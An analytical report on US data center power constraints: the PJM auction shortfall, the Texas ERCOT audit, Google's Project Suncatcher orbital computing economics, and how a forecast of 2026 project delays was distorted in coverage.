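High prices are supposed to attract new power plants, but the July auction brought in only 525 MW of new capacity, including upgrades to existing plants. Part of the reason is the price cap, which PJM agreed with state governors and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Without it, the auction would have cost $29.7 billion. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research told Utility Dive that new plants need "significantly more" than $325 to make financial sense. In the previous auction, about 810 MW of capacity went unsold because its owners asked for more than the cap, according to PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report*.

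Another reason, according to New Jersey's report, is that investors don't know how much of the forecast data center demand will arrive, and PJM is considering large changes to its market rules. Someone who builds a gas plant for data centers that never open could lose a lot of money, so uncertainty about demand discourages the new power supply that data centers would need if they did open.

Grid costs also reach households through rate cases, in which a utility asks its state regulator to approve what it may charge for new lines, substations and other expenses. A large new customer can lower other people's bills if the grid has spare capacity, because it shares the cost of existing lines. But other people's bills can rise if the utility has to build for a customer that then uses less power than promised or never arrives, so regulators increasingly want developers to commit money before utilities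 start building.

### What regulators decided in 2026

The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved the batch process on 18 June 2026. The process resulted from Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law that also required the commission to make large customers disclose whether they have similar requests elsewhere in Texas. The commission had until December 2026 to finish the disclosure rules.

Less than seven weeks later, on 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the ERCOT queue and paused new connections until the audit was done. ERCOT delayed its Batch Zero review, according to Walton (2026) in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*. The research firm BloombergNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center demand and cost projects up to $15 billion, Patel (2026) reported in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data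 Center Load*.

Besides electricity, Abbott's audit required regulators to examine each project's ownership, public subsidies, water use and plans for addressing its effects on the community. Residents in Indiana and Missouri had raised many of the same issues at rezoning hearings. Texas tied these issues to grid connections, so a project that failed to meet state requirements could be refused one.

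ERCOT missed its 7 August deadline for classifying projects. The commission allowed it to continue on a revised schedule, and ERCOT sent out provisional classifications on 3 September, according to its *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that the audit was due to finish in December and that officials said the pause could affect ERCOT's next long-term demand forecast.

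In PJM's region, regulators focused on supply. FERC approved a temporary fast track for up to ten power projects that have a state's support and are ready to build. In July 2026 PJM was also preparing two proposals for FERC. One was a special "backstop" purchase of capacity, planned for September, to reduce the shortfall. The other, "Connect and Manage", would let large new loads join the grid sooner if they agreed to use less power when supplies ran low.

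The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, wanted PJM to go further and remove data centers that bring no new supply from the capacity auction. The idea is appealing because data centers account for more than a third of the latest bill, according to Monitoring Analytics. But those data centers would have a weaker claim on power during shortages, and the plan's success would depend largely on whether operators could actually switch them off.

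### Ways round the queue

A developer can avoid part of the wait by generating its own electricity. Under the new Texas rules, a site with its own gas turbines or solar panels needs less transmission capacity, so ERCOT can approve a larger data center there. But the developer has to compete with utilities for scarce turbines and get air permits. If it burns gas, it may also need a pipeline, like the one that has held up Oracle's New Mexico campus.

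A data center might get power sooner by building next to an existing power station, but that station may already be serving other customers. Texas now restricts such arrangements for plants that existed before September 2025, so that the grid operator, ERCOT, can still use their power in an emergency. The restriction does not apply to a new plant that opens together with its data center.

A data center can sometimes connect sooner by agreeing to flexible demand. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, will let a data center connect before all the necessary lines are finished if ERCOT can automatically cut the site's consumption when nearby lines are overloaded. The site gets part of its power early and can use more when the local grid has spare capacity. Google has signed flexible-demand deals with utilities.

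Flexibility helps most where the shortage lasts a few hours a year, and much less where a line is overloaded every afternoon, because the data center would have to cut back every day and leave expensive chips idle. Customers in PJM have shown little new interest in being flexible, even at record prices. Demand response, which pays customers to use less at critical times, fell by 277 MW to 7,365 MW in the July auction.

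Large customers can also pay for new supply directly. In June 2026 PJM began matching them with companies willing to build power plants or storage under contracts that often last ten years or more. These contracts give investors the certainty that the auctions lack, but a new plant still needs permits, equipment and a grid connection.

### Does the United States have enough power?

Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's global head of data center energy, told a conference in the fall of 2026 that the real bottlenecks are permitting and grid interconnection studies, according to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*. The news site The Information held the conference. If she is right, governments could shorten the wait fairly quickly if they chose to, whereas a shortage of power plants would take years to fix.

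Evidence from Texas supports her point about studies. Most of the queue had not reached the study stage in April 2026, results under the old procedure kept going out of date, and projects in Batch Zero will not know their allocation until spring 2027. The governor's audit then added a delay unrelated to any shortage of generators. Companies have also asked to connect about 463 GW of new generation and storage to the Texas grid, nearly as much as the large loads have requested. These proposals are no more certain to be built than the data centers, and about 72% of the capacity is solar or batteries, so the total is a poor guide to how much power would be available on a winter night. But it suggests that developers are willing to build.

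Corio's view also has support in PJM's territory. The Electric Power Supply Association, which represents independent power producers, said its industry had responded to higher prices with tens of gigawatts of projects. It blamed their slow progress partly on permitting, siting and interconnection. PJM is working with Tapestry, a Google project, on using AI to shorten its studies of new power plants. Google therefore has a direct interest in the problem Corio describes and some first-hand knowledge of it.

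PJM's auction results are harder to reconcile with her claim. The region has missed its reliability requirement twice in a row, by more than six gigawatts each time, and very little new capacity is on the way. Faster studies would help power plants waiting to connect, but wouldn't produce turbines or raise the price investors receive. Executives at Ascend Analytics, an energy consultancy, named generation as the main constraint in Texas. The firm expects more than 80% of new large loads seeking a connection to have no matching generation by 2030.

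That percentage may overstate the shortage, because it compares supply with a queue that includes many projects nobody will build. If only a fifth of the queue were built, generation for that fifth would be enough. PJM's shortfall also depends on a forecast, though a firmer one, and would shrink if fewer data centers opened than PJM expects.

"Enough power" can also mean two things. The first is that American power plants could produce much more electricity over a year than they do, since many of them stand idle outside the busiest hours. Corio's claim is reasonable in that sense, and it fits Google's interest in data centers that can use less power at peak hours. The second is that data centers could run at full load through the worst hours of 2028 without cutting into the grid's safety margin. That is not true in PJM, whose region includes northern Virginia. Permits and studies are a large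 part of the delay, and probably the largest part in Texas at present, but if they were all completed tomorrow, many developers would still be waiting for transformers, lines and power plants.

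## Google's plan for computing in orbit, November 2025

Google announced Project Suncatcher, its plan for computing in orbit, on 4 November 2025. It called the project a "moonshot", its term for ambitious long-range research, and compared it with its early work on self-driving cars and quantum computers. Google did not mention two advantages of a data center in orbit, which would need no rezoning vote and no connection to the power grid.

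### The reasons Google gave

Google's argument starts from AI's energy needs. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, expect AI to spread through the whole economy and its electricity demand to keep growing, even as each query uses less. The Sun emits more than 100 trillion times the power that humanity generates as electricity. Because getting solar power from space to Earth has always been difficult, they propose putting the computers in space. Beals (2025), in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, concluded that "space may be the best place to scale AI compute". Google's *Meet Project Suncatcher, a research moonshot* (2025), a short notice for the general public, gives much the same reason.

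None of these documents mentions local opposition or grid delays. The closest reference is to a side benefit. Beals wrote that the approach "minimizes impact on terrestrial resources", and the design paper gives land and water as examples. Residents of Santiago and Indianapolis had fought Google over water, so the company may have had such disputes in mind. The energy argument concerns how much energy AI will use in the long run, not the wait for a grid connection.

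Google's silence is only weak evidence about its motives, because a company has little to gain from announcing that towns are turning it away and is unlikely to do so in a technical paper. Engineers outside Google have been more direct about the grid. In *Designing Dense Satellite Clusters for Distributed Space-based Datacenters*, Pénot and Balakrishnan (2026) expect power availability to become the main limit on new data centers soon. In *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Turyshev (2026) describes computing in orbit as an attempt to avoid the difficulty of getting power to a site on time.

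### An orbit in near-constant sunlight

Google wants to put its satellites in a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit. They would pass close to both poles and follow the line between day and night, so the Sun would always shine on them from the side. The pull of Earth's bulge at the equator turns the plane of the orbit. At the right height and angle, the plane turns once a year, so it keeps facing the Sun.

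In a more ordinary orbit at 550 km, a satellite can spend up to 36 minutes of each 95-minute lap in Earth's shadow, according to Turyshev, so it needs heavy batteries and extra panels to charge them. A dawn-dusk orbit avoids nearly all of that, but signals take longer to reach some places on the ground.

Google estimates that a panel in this orbit collects up to eight times as much solar energy in a year as one at a middle latitude on Earth. Pénot and Balakrishnan, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), put the advantage at about five times. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 watts per square meter, so orbit has an eightfold advantage over a site that averages about 170 watts per square meter over the year, including nights and clouds, and a fivefold advantage over one that averages about 270. A developer who can build in a desert would therefore gain less by going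 to orbit.

### Satellites a few hundred meters apart

A large AI model runs on many chips that exchange data constantly. Google's chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), each communicate at hundreds of gigabits per second. Commercially available laser links for satellites carry between 1 and 100 gigabits per second in total. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that each link between satellites would need to carry about 10 terabits per second, at least 100 times as much.

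Google proposes to link its satellites with the optical equipment used in data centers on the ground, which sends many colors of light down one path, each carrying its own data. The equipment needs hundreds of microwatts of light at the receiving end, but a satellite link usually delivers about one microwatt because a laser beam spreads as it travels. After 5,000 km the beam covers a circle at least 95 meters in radius, and a 10 cm telescope catches almost none of it. Halving the distance quadruples the light received, so Google would fly the satellites very close together. At a few hundred meters, several beams can also run side by side between the same two satellites.

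Google tested one piece of this in a laboratory, where a single pair of transceivers sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction across a short gap of open air. Both directions together came to less than a fifth of the target. The higher rate has only been calculated, on the basis that 24 channels of 400 gigabits per second each would give 9.6 terabits per second. The test also did not involve moving satellites, which would have to keep their beams aimed at each other.

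The formation exists only in computer models. Google's example has 81 satellites within 1 km of a central one, at a height of 650 km, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. No operator has flown so many satellites this close together. Each satellite follows a slightly different path around Earth, but all take the same time to complete an orbit, so the group stays together without firing engines. Seen from the center, the cluster stretches and shrinks twice per orbit. Earth's bulge gradually pulls the pattern apart. The team calculates that a small change to the cluster's shape would keep this drift below 3 meters per second per year for each kilometer from the center, and expects corrections to need only modest amounts of fuel.

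Google's layout leaves a lot of room unused. Pénot and Balakrishnan fit 367 satellites into the same 1 km radius with the same minimum spacing of 100 meters. They tilt the plane of the cluster so that every satellite circles the center at a constant distance. The cluster then turns like a wheel, so satellites can be packed more tightly and keep the same neighbors in view of their lasers. Google chose its square grid mainly because it is simple to describe, and expected the design to change. The MIT layout is only a model, and some of its satellites would have to serve as network switches.

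Even a full cluster would be small by industry standards. Google did not set a size for its satellites, but it used SpaceX's Starlink v2 mini, which generates about 28 kilowatts (kW), as its best comparison. At that output, 81 satellites would produce 2.3 MW, and matching a 1 GW data center would take about 440 clusters.

Google preferred many small satellites to the single giant structure described by the company Starcloud, because robots or astronauts would have to assemble such a structure in space. Smaller satellites can also be launched a few at a time.

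The cluster must also exchange data with the ground. Google considers radio good enough for a pilot and wants lasers later. But a satellite is in view of a ground station only part of the time, and clouds block lasers. Turyshev calculates that a laser link that peaks at 100 gigabits per second would average only 7 to 14. This favors work that needs a lot of computation but little data transfer with the ground, such as training a model on data already stored in orbit.

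### Shedding heat without air or water

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. On the ground, air and water carry the heat away. A satellite has neither around it, so it has to give off the heat as infrared radiation from large panels called radiators.

A radiator's heat output rises with the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero. At 350 kelvin (77°C), one square meter gives off about 650 watts under Turyshev's assumptions, so radiating a megawatt would require about 1,500 square meters. Real radiators must be larger because they also absorb heat from the Sun, Earth and the satellite itself. His base case for 1 megawatt of computing requires 2,500 square meters of radiator and 5,640 square meters of solar panel. A gigawatt would require 2.5 square kilometers of radiator, spread over thousands of satellites.

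Hotter radiators can be smaller. Raising their temperature from 350 to 385 kelvin cuts the ideal area by about a third, but the chips have to withstand the extra heat. Google plans to move heat from the chips to the radiators through heat pipes, preferably with no moving parts that could break. It reported no test of this system and listed cooling among the problems still to solve.

### Radiation tests on TPUs

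Google's most thorough measurements concern radiation, which damages chips in two ways. Electric charge builds up inside them over the years and wears them out, and a single particle can change a stored value.

To imitate radiation in orbit, the team placed a Trillium TPU and its host server in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis, and ran memory tests, calculations and a working AI model on them. They expected a chip in orbit to receive about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. The chip's memory was the first part to malfunction, at 2,000 rad. Accumulated radiation caused no permanent failure up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose the team gave a single chip.

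The result is encouraging for a commercial chip, but the safety margin depends on shielding. Google's estimate of 750 rad assumes the equivalent of 10 mm of aluminum. For a similar orbit, Turyshev cites a dose of about 5,000 rad over five years behind 3.5 mm. That dose is below the level at which chips might fail permanently, but well above the level at which the memory began to show errors. Thicker shielding solves the problem but adds mass, which raises launch costs.

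Instant errors are harder to deal with because some go unnoticed. The TPU made about one silent error, a wrong result with no warning, for every 17 rad of radiation. In orbit, that would be about nine a year per chip. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a chip giving one answer a second would make one error per 3 million answers, a rate they consider probably acceptable.

Training is more exposed, since one run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks and an unnoticed error can spread through the model. At the measured rate, a run on 1,000 chips would have about 24 silent errors a day. Data centers on the ground have silent errors too, and software can catch some of them. JLL's preference for training in orbit makes sense for communications, but Google left the effect of radiation errors on training for further study.

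Google planned to test the hardware in space with two Planet Labs prototype satellites, due to launch by early 2027. The first reached orbit on 1 October 2026 (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). Its experiments are due to run for a year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*).

### From a launch price to a yearly cost

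The cost model in the design paper compares the price of launching a solar-powered satellite with the price of electricity on the ground. It works as follows:

yearly launch cost per kW = (launch price per kg × satellite mass) ÷ (power in kW × years in service)

The team estimated the Starlink v2 mini's power from the size of its solar panels. The panels cover about 105 square meters, and with cells on 90% of that area converting 22% of sunlight into electricity, they produce roughly 28 kW. The satellite weighs 575 kg, or a little over 20 kg per kilowatt. At $200 per kilogram, launch costs about $4,060 per kilowatt, or about $810 per kilowatt per year over five years of service.

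American data centers pay between 6 and 25 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity. Over a year, including the power used for cooling and other overheads, this comes to between $570 and $3,000 per kilowatt. If launches cost $200 per kilogram, launching a kilowatt of solar power would cost about as much as buying a kilowatt on the ground.

The threshold depends on the price of the power used for comparison. By the same method, launch costs would match the cost of the cheapest American power at about $140 per kilogram and the most expensive at about $740. Google also chose $200 because SpaceX and others often cite it as the price below which launch might stop being the main obstacle to large projects in space.

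The cost depends as much on the satellite's design as on the rocket. At $200 per kilogram, launching a OneWeb communications satellite would cost $7,500 per kilowatt a year, because it is far heavier than a Starlink for the power it produces. Starlink has the lowest cost of the four satellites in Google's comparison, but it does not carry racks of AI chips. Turyshev estimates that an orbital data center would weigh 34 to 59 kg for each kilowatt delivered to the computers. At 40 kg, the yearly cost would be $1,600 per kilowatt, which is still within the range for power on the ground but about twice Google's figure for Starlink.

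Google's date of around 2035 comes from a learning curve, the tendency of a product to get cheaper as its makers gain experience. The team calculated from SpaceX's history that the price of launching a kilogram fell by about 20% each time the total mass launched doubled. Their projection starts at the introduction of the Falcon Heavy rocket, when the price was $1,800 and SpaceX had launched about 400 tonnes. Reaching $200 would take almost ten doublings, or about 370,000 more tonnes. That is about 1,800 flights of Starship, SpaceX's much larger new rocket, or 180 a year for ten years. Reaching $300 would take about 70% less mass.

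As a check, the team estimated what a Starship flight would cost SpaceX. If each part flew ten times, the cost would be about $60 per kilogram, and customers would pay less than $250 per kilogram even if SpaceX kept 75% of the price as profit.

Both methods assume that Starship flies often and that SpaceX can reuse it. The team acknowledged that the learning curve also depends heavily on its starting point, because halving the price takes about three doublings of launched mass. The team thinks launches are unlikely to grow this fast without large new customers outside SpaceX, and suggests that AI in orbit could be one of them. The plan is therefore somewhat circular, because the cheap launches that orbital data centers need might depend on demand from those data centers.

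Even if the forecast is right, launch costs will fall too late to help the projects now waiting for electricity. A developer who asked for 100 MW in northern Virginia in 2026 could expect it in about 2033, a couple of years before Google thinks launch might become cheap enough.

### The same calculation at 2026 prices

SpaceX lists a Falcon 9 launch at $74 million in 2026, and the rocket can carry at most 22,000 kg to low orbit, according to the trade publication New Space Economy. That works out to about $3,400 per kilogram. This is a best case, since few customers fill a rocket and SpaceX can lift that much only by discarding the whole rocket. Small satellites usually share a rocket. SpaceX's *Smallsat Rideshare Program* charges $350,000 for the first 50 kg and the same rate, $7,000 per kilogram, beyond that. Google's prototype launched on a shared flight of this kind with 130 payloads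 on board, according to Next Spaceflight.

The table applies Google's method to these prices, using the mass and power of the Starlink v2 mini.

| Launch price per kg | Multiple of threshold | Launch cost per kW | Cost per kW per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 (Google's threshold) | 1 | $4,060 | $810 |
| $3,400 (full Falcon 9) | 17 | $69,000 | $13,800 |
| $7,000 (shared ride) | 35 | $142,000 | $28,400 |

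A kilowatt of power launched on a full Falcon 9 costs 5 to 24 times as much per year as one bought on the ground. Launching a 1 GW data center would cost about $69 billion. Its satellites would weigh more than 20,000 tonnes and fill over 900 Falcon 9 flights, while SpaceX had made just over 110 launches in 2026 by the start of October.

Prices have also risen. SpaceX listed the same Falcon 9 launch at $67 million in 2022 and $70 million in 2025, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX’s Tuesday twilight Falcon 9 rocket launch sends 29 Starlink satellites* (2026). An earlier version of SpaceX's rideshare page lists a price of $6,000 per kilogram. Inflation explains at least part of these increases, but SpaceX kept gaining experience over these years, and its customers have not seen the savings that a learning curve would predict.

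Spaceflight Now cites a report that a reusable Falcon 9 launch costs SpaceX about $15 million. If so, SpaceX keeps about 80% of the list price, slightly more than the 75% that Google took as the highest estimate. Even if SpaceX charged only its own cost and the rocket carried more than a reusable flight can lift, the price would be about $680 per kilogram. Google therefore needs both a cheaper rocket and enough competition to make SpaceX pass on the savings. The design paper mentions Blue Origin as a likely rival.

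### Costs outside the comparison

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues state that their calculation is not a full economic analysis. It includes the cost of launching a satellite but not of building one. This favors orbit, because the price of electricity on the ground includes the cost of the power plant, while the $810 covers only the launch of the solar panels that generate power in orbit.

The model also leaves out the cost of buildings. This omission favors data centers on the ground, since a satellite needs no land or roof. In Turyshev's comparison, the building, cooling and electrical equipment of a data center on Earth cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, not counting chips. If a satellite weighs 40 kg per kilowatt, its owner can spend $250 to $1,000 per kilogram on building and launching it and still match the ground. At Google's launch price of $200 per kilogram, that leaves $50 to $800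 per kilogram to build the spacecraft and cover ground stations and operations. However, the comparison doesn't count the years of electricity bills that a satellite would avoid.

Google excluded chips because a data center needs them whether it is on Earth or in orbit. Excluding them is fair only if a chip does as much useful work in orbit as on Earth. A technician can cheaply replace a TPU that fails on the ground, but nobody can do that in orbit. Google's simplest solution is to launch spares, which add mass and sit idle until a TPU fails.

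Whole satellites fail too. In Turyshev's model, losing 10% of them each year would raise the cost of the computing delivered over five years by 27%, and losing 20% would raise it by 58%. Chips also quickly fall behind newer ones. If chips on the ground improved by 20% a year and 10% of satellites failed each year, the increase would be 93%. Upgrading chips in orbit requires launching new satellites, while an owner on the ground can install new chips in the same building and keep its grid connection.

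Later estimates of the full cost vary widely. TechRadar reported in November 2026 that Google's Amanda Peterson Corio put it at up to 100 times the cost on Earth.

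## The estimate that up to half of 2026 projects would be late, February to April 2026

Orbital data centers have to compete with those on the ground. On 24 February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate predicted that many of the ground data centers due that year would open late. This forecast was more cautious than the later claim about American cancellations that was based on it, though the firm's wording added to the confusion between the two.

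### What Sightline counted

Sightline tracks data centers larger than 50 MW that developers have announced since January 2024. In February it was tracking 777 worldwide, with a planned capacity of 190 GW. In the public summary, *Data center outlook*, Wang (2026) counted roughly 140 projects due to open in 2026, totaling at least 16 GW. Only about 5 GW of that was under construction, and Sightline could see no construction on the other 11 GW or so.

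Sightline's sample overrepresents ambitious schedules because it leaves out data centers announced before 2024. Every project in its 2026 group had therefore promised to open within three years of being announced. Developing a data center can take more than four years, so the sample is missing some of the projects most likely to open in 2026.

The firm's main evidence was the record for 2025. Of 110 projects due that year, 26% were late and another 10% had quietly moved their opening dates, according to passages from the full report in OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026). Elsewhere in the report, the analysts apply the 26% to capacity instead of projects, as Wang does in her summary. Both can be true only if the late projects were about as large as the rest, so the 2025 record is less exact than it looks.

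Few companies make such delays easy to check. The developer QTS publishes the status of its sites. Latitude Media reported that about a quarter of QTS's nearly 5 GW pipeline was still under construction despite commitments to open by the end of 2025. Amazon, Meta and the Stargate project do not share their timelines.

### From 69% to a range of 30 to 50%

Sightline forecast that 30 to 50% of the 16 GW due in 2026 would be late, but its typical build time of 12 to 18 months implies a higher share. At that pace, a site that broke ground the day after the report came out would open between February and August 2027. All 11 GW with no visible construction, 69% of the total, would therefore miss 2026, along with any of the other 5 GW that ran late.

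Wang published no calculation connecting the two numbers. She wrote that, given the 2025 record, "it wouldn't be surprising" if 30 to 50% ended up delayed. The 26% and the 10% add up to 36%, near the bottom of that range. She also told Latitude Media that developers had planned the 2025 projects before demand for AI accelerated and before the current shortages of labor and equipment, so she expected the 2026 projects to face "even steeper challenges". That supports a forecast above 36% but doesn't explain why the range stops at 50%. She seems to have started from the 2025 record and adjusted it upward by judgment.

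The table shows what each share would mean if all 5 GW under construction opened on time.

| Share that slips | GW late | GW opening in 2026 | Of which from the 11 GW not visibly started |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.8 | 11.2 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 69% | 11 | 5 | 0 |

For the forecast to hold, between 3 and 6.2 GW had to open within about ten months at sites where Sightline Climate had seen no construction. Even the unusually fast first phase of the Nebius site in New Jersey took about that long. The forecast therefore makes sense only if builders had already started on part of the 11 GW without Sightline noticing, or could work much faster than usual. Sightline was blunter in its March newsletter, writing that "only 5GW is real right now".

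Axios reported that nearly 6 GW opened in 2025, a record. Even if half of the capacity due in 2026 were late, the remaining 8 GW would exceed that record by about a third. Wang herself told Axios that 2026 was on track to set a new record.

### Three causes, with no shares

Sightline blamed the delays on power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and community opposition. Neither Wang's summary nor the published passages of the full report give the share of delays due to any one cause, so the forecast can't show how much capacity residents held up.

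Some of Sightline's other findings suggest that power mattered a good deal. Developers planned to connect more than half of the data centers due in 2026 to the grid, Latitude Media reported, and to run only 3% entirely on their own power plants. They had not disclosed how a quarter would get electricity. Texas attracts developers with the promise of fast connections, but six of its projects from 2025 were running late. The effect of opposition is harder to measure from this data. Sightline had recorded nine cancellations for any reason, about 1% of the projects it tracked.

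A single delay can also have several causes. Core Scientific, which runs data centers for the cloud company CoreWeave, fell behind schedule at its campus in Denton, Texas, in 2025. Knuhtsen and colleagues list permitting problems, a redesign to suit new Nvidia chips, bad weather and possibly an exploded transformer. Dividing the lost months among those causes would be guesswork. Neither the weather nor the redesign fits under any of Sightline's three headings.

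According to Sightline's full report, most of Google's planned sites relied on the grid, which exposed the company to the delays Sightline described. But Google had recently acquired Intersect Power, an energy developer with about 10.8 GW of solar, storage and gas projects, which already gave it a way to power data centers on Earth without relying on the grid. Sightline expected Google to have one of the largest groups of data centers with their own power supply once it confirmed the sites.

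### How "delayed" became "cancelled"

Coverage of the estimate raised the possibility of cancellation from the first day. Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, wrote that about a third of the data centers due in 2026 would be delayed "or may never be built at all". Wang gave some grounds for this when she told Hiar that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead. Her own summary was titled "half of 2026 pipeline may not materialize", which omits the lower end of the range and could easily mean that the projects will never be built. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026), published the same morning, kept the range and mentioned only delays, but left out community opposition.

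According to Sightline, about 12 GW of the capacity due in 2026 was in the United States, and builders had started on about a third of it. Wilkins (2026), in *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open*, credits the writer Ed Zitron with first drawing attention to Sightline's research, shortly before Bloomberg used it in its 1 April article about Chinese electrical parts.

Other outlets' accounts of that article suggest that Bloomberg had also already changed the range to "half" and added cancellation to delay. Semafor's *US data center buildout slows on supply hurdles* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* (2026) both attribute to it the claim that close to half of the American projects planned for 2026 would be delayed or cancelled. Applying the estimate to the United States instead of the world was less misleading,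 because the country accounts for three quarters of the 16 GW and about two thirds of its capacity had no visible construction, similar to the worldwide share.

Retellings added their own errors. The Tom's Hardware headline presented the forecast as something that had already happened. Wilkins wrote that projects not yet under construction "likely will be" cancelled, which goes well beyond Sightline's published forecast. TechSpot (2026) presented the 140 worldwide projects as American and gave the announced capacity as 16 GW instead of 11 GW. It also reported that only about half of recent projects were meeting their completion targets, although Sightline's figure for 2025 was nearly two thirds.

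GlobeSt's *Data Centers Stall as US-China Trade Tensions Deepen* (2026) attributed the delays solely to America's reliance on Chinese electrical equipment. The trade figures in Tom's Hardware don't fit that explanation well. The biggest foreign suppliers of high-power transformers were Canada, Mexico and South Korea. Imports from China had grown from fewer than 1,500 units in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025, so Chinese factories were helping to ease the shortage. A trade dispute could cut off that supply and delay future projects, but it doesn't explain why other sites were already behind schedule.

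By October the claim no longer specified the year either. The headline of Stacker's *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026) described nearly half of "all planned projects" as delayed or cancelled. This version is easy to confuse with separate estimates of how many projects developers will never build. *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built* (Robb, 2026) reported one from the Uptime Institute in January, a month before Sightline's forecast. In March, Fortune (2026) reported the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's estimate that only a third of a 241 GW pipeline was under active development and that many of the other projects would never be built.

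Those estimates cover proposals for many years ahead, and they are plausible because announcing a data center is easy. Miller (2026) reports in *Data Centers and Power* that Aurora Energy Research found that companies that had never run a data center accounted for 145 GW of the 277 GW it tracked. Wang had also found that delays were worst among smaller and newer companies. But a high failure rate among proposals for 2030 is weak evidence of how many data centers would open in 2026.

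### The Currence outlook

Sightline Climate's founders, Zou and Taylor, announced in June that the company was changing its name to Currence, in a letter in *The IPO boom is back, baby!*. Articles that began crediting the forecast to Currence that summer therefore refer to the same company. Later in June, the Bloomberg columnist Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, cited Currence for the view that perhaps half of the year's projects would be late. Denning did not include cancellations in that figure.

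On 27 July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) described a "recent" outlook from Currence. The figures were the same as in February: 777 projects, 190 GW in total, 16 GW due in 2026, 5 GW under construction, 11 GW announced, and 30 to 50% likely to slip. A new count would have changed at least some of these after five months of building, and by then Currence was advertising a database of more than 1,000 data center projects. The July outlook was the February forecast under a new name, so it does not confirm or update the earlier figures.

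Zou and Taylor made one new claim, that roughly half of announced American capacity will never be built. This claim concerns cancellation rather than delay, and it isn't limited to 2026. They made it while launching a product that helps customers distinguish real projects from those that exist only in press releases.

### Forecasts from other firms

SynMax, which checks construction sites by satellite, independently reached a similar figure. It estimated that almost 40% of American projects due in 2026 were at risk of opening more than three months late, according to a summary of a Financial Times article of 17 April by Delfineo (2026). Sightline counts a project as late only if it misses 2026 altogether, so a data center due in March that opens in October is late only for SynMax, while one due in December that opens in January is late only for Sightline. The similar percentages are therefore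 partly a coincidence, but both firms found a large gap between developers' schedules and actual construction. SynMax also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) offered the firm's satellite data as a way to see which companies' earnings were most exposed.

Blunt (2026) also reported delays, writing in the Wall Street Journal article *America’s Data Center Build-Out Is Falling Way Behind Schedule* on 2 June that construction had fallen further behind schedule in recent months. Blunt attributed the delays partly to supply-chain backlogs, permitting fights and the availability of power.

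Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute the whole account. In the six months to June, SemiAnalysis's forecast of how much capacity hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%. Its forecast for colocation, space that data center owners rent to other companies, changed by less than 5%. Knuhtsen and colleagues also argue that Sightline's count of capacity under construction is far too low, because their satellite images show more than 5 GW at the two largest hyperscalers' sites alone.

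That comparison may not be fair. Sightline's 5 GW covers only data centers due in 2026. According to Wilkins, the firm counted another 6.3 GW under construction for 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues do not say whether their total excludes such sites. They also treat the 5 GW as an American figure, although Sightline gave it as a global one.

Knuhtsen and colleagues are more convincing about the projects that had not started. Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus, Data City, with the first 300 MW due in 2026, and satellite images have shown no physical progress since. APR Energy promised the first phase of a Texas campus for early 2026 while it was still looking for a developer and customers. Another Texas project, Cloudburst, planned to open 50 MW of its 1.2 GW in 2026, but some public estimates counted all 1.2 GW as due that year. SemiAnalysis places early-stage projects like these in 2028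 or later, so its forecast hardly changes when they miss their dates. Knuhtsen and colleagues don't show that Sightline counted any of the three projects, but Sightline's reliance on announced dates makes such errors likely.

Sightline and SemiAnalysis could both be right, because Sightline compared the year's openings with what developers had promised, while SemiAnalysis compared them with what it already expected. Sightline's comparison is useful for judging announcements, but SemiAnalysis's is more informative for a company that needs computing power, since nobody loses capacity when a project that was never going to open misses its date. If SemiAnalysis is right, there was no sudden loss of capacity in the spring of 2026 that could have led Google to consider orbital data centers.

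### What opened in 2026

By early December 2026, with a few weeks left in the forecast period, there appeared to be no complete public count of the data centers that had opened that year. Most of the available figures do not measure openings.

In the first half of the year, construction reached a record and the capacity of the main American markets rose to 10.9 GW, with only 1.4% vacant, according to *CBRE* (Vincent, 2026), an account of the property firm's research. In February, *U.S. Data Center Construction Fell Amid Permit and Power Delays* (Gittelsohn, 2026) had reported a slowdown, which these figures suggest did not last. But the 10.9 GW includes data centers that opened in earlier years, and low vacancy shows only that demand exceeded supply, which could happen whether new buildings were late or on time. In late November, *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (Cawley, 2026)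 reported that AI was still filling new space as soon as builders finished it.

JLL reported that customers in North America took up a record 25 GW in the first half of 2026, according to ServerNews' *В I полугодии 2026 года ЦОД в Северной Америке* (2026). That is more than Sightline expected to open worldwide in the whole year, so much of it must be contracts for data centers that aren't yet running, which makes JLL's figure even easier to misread.

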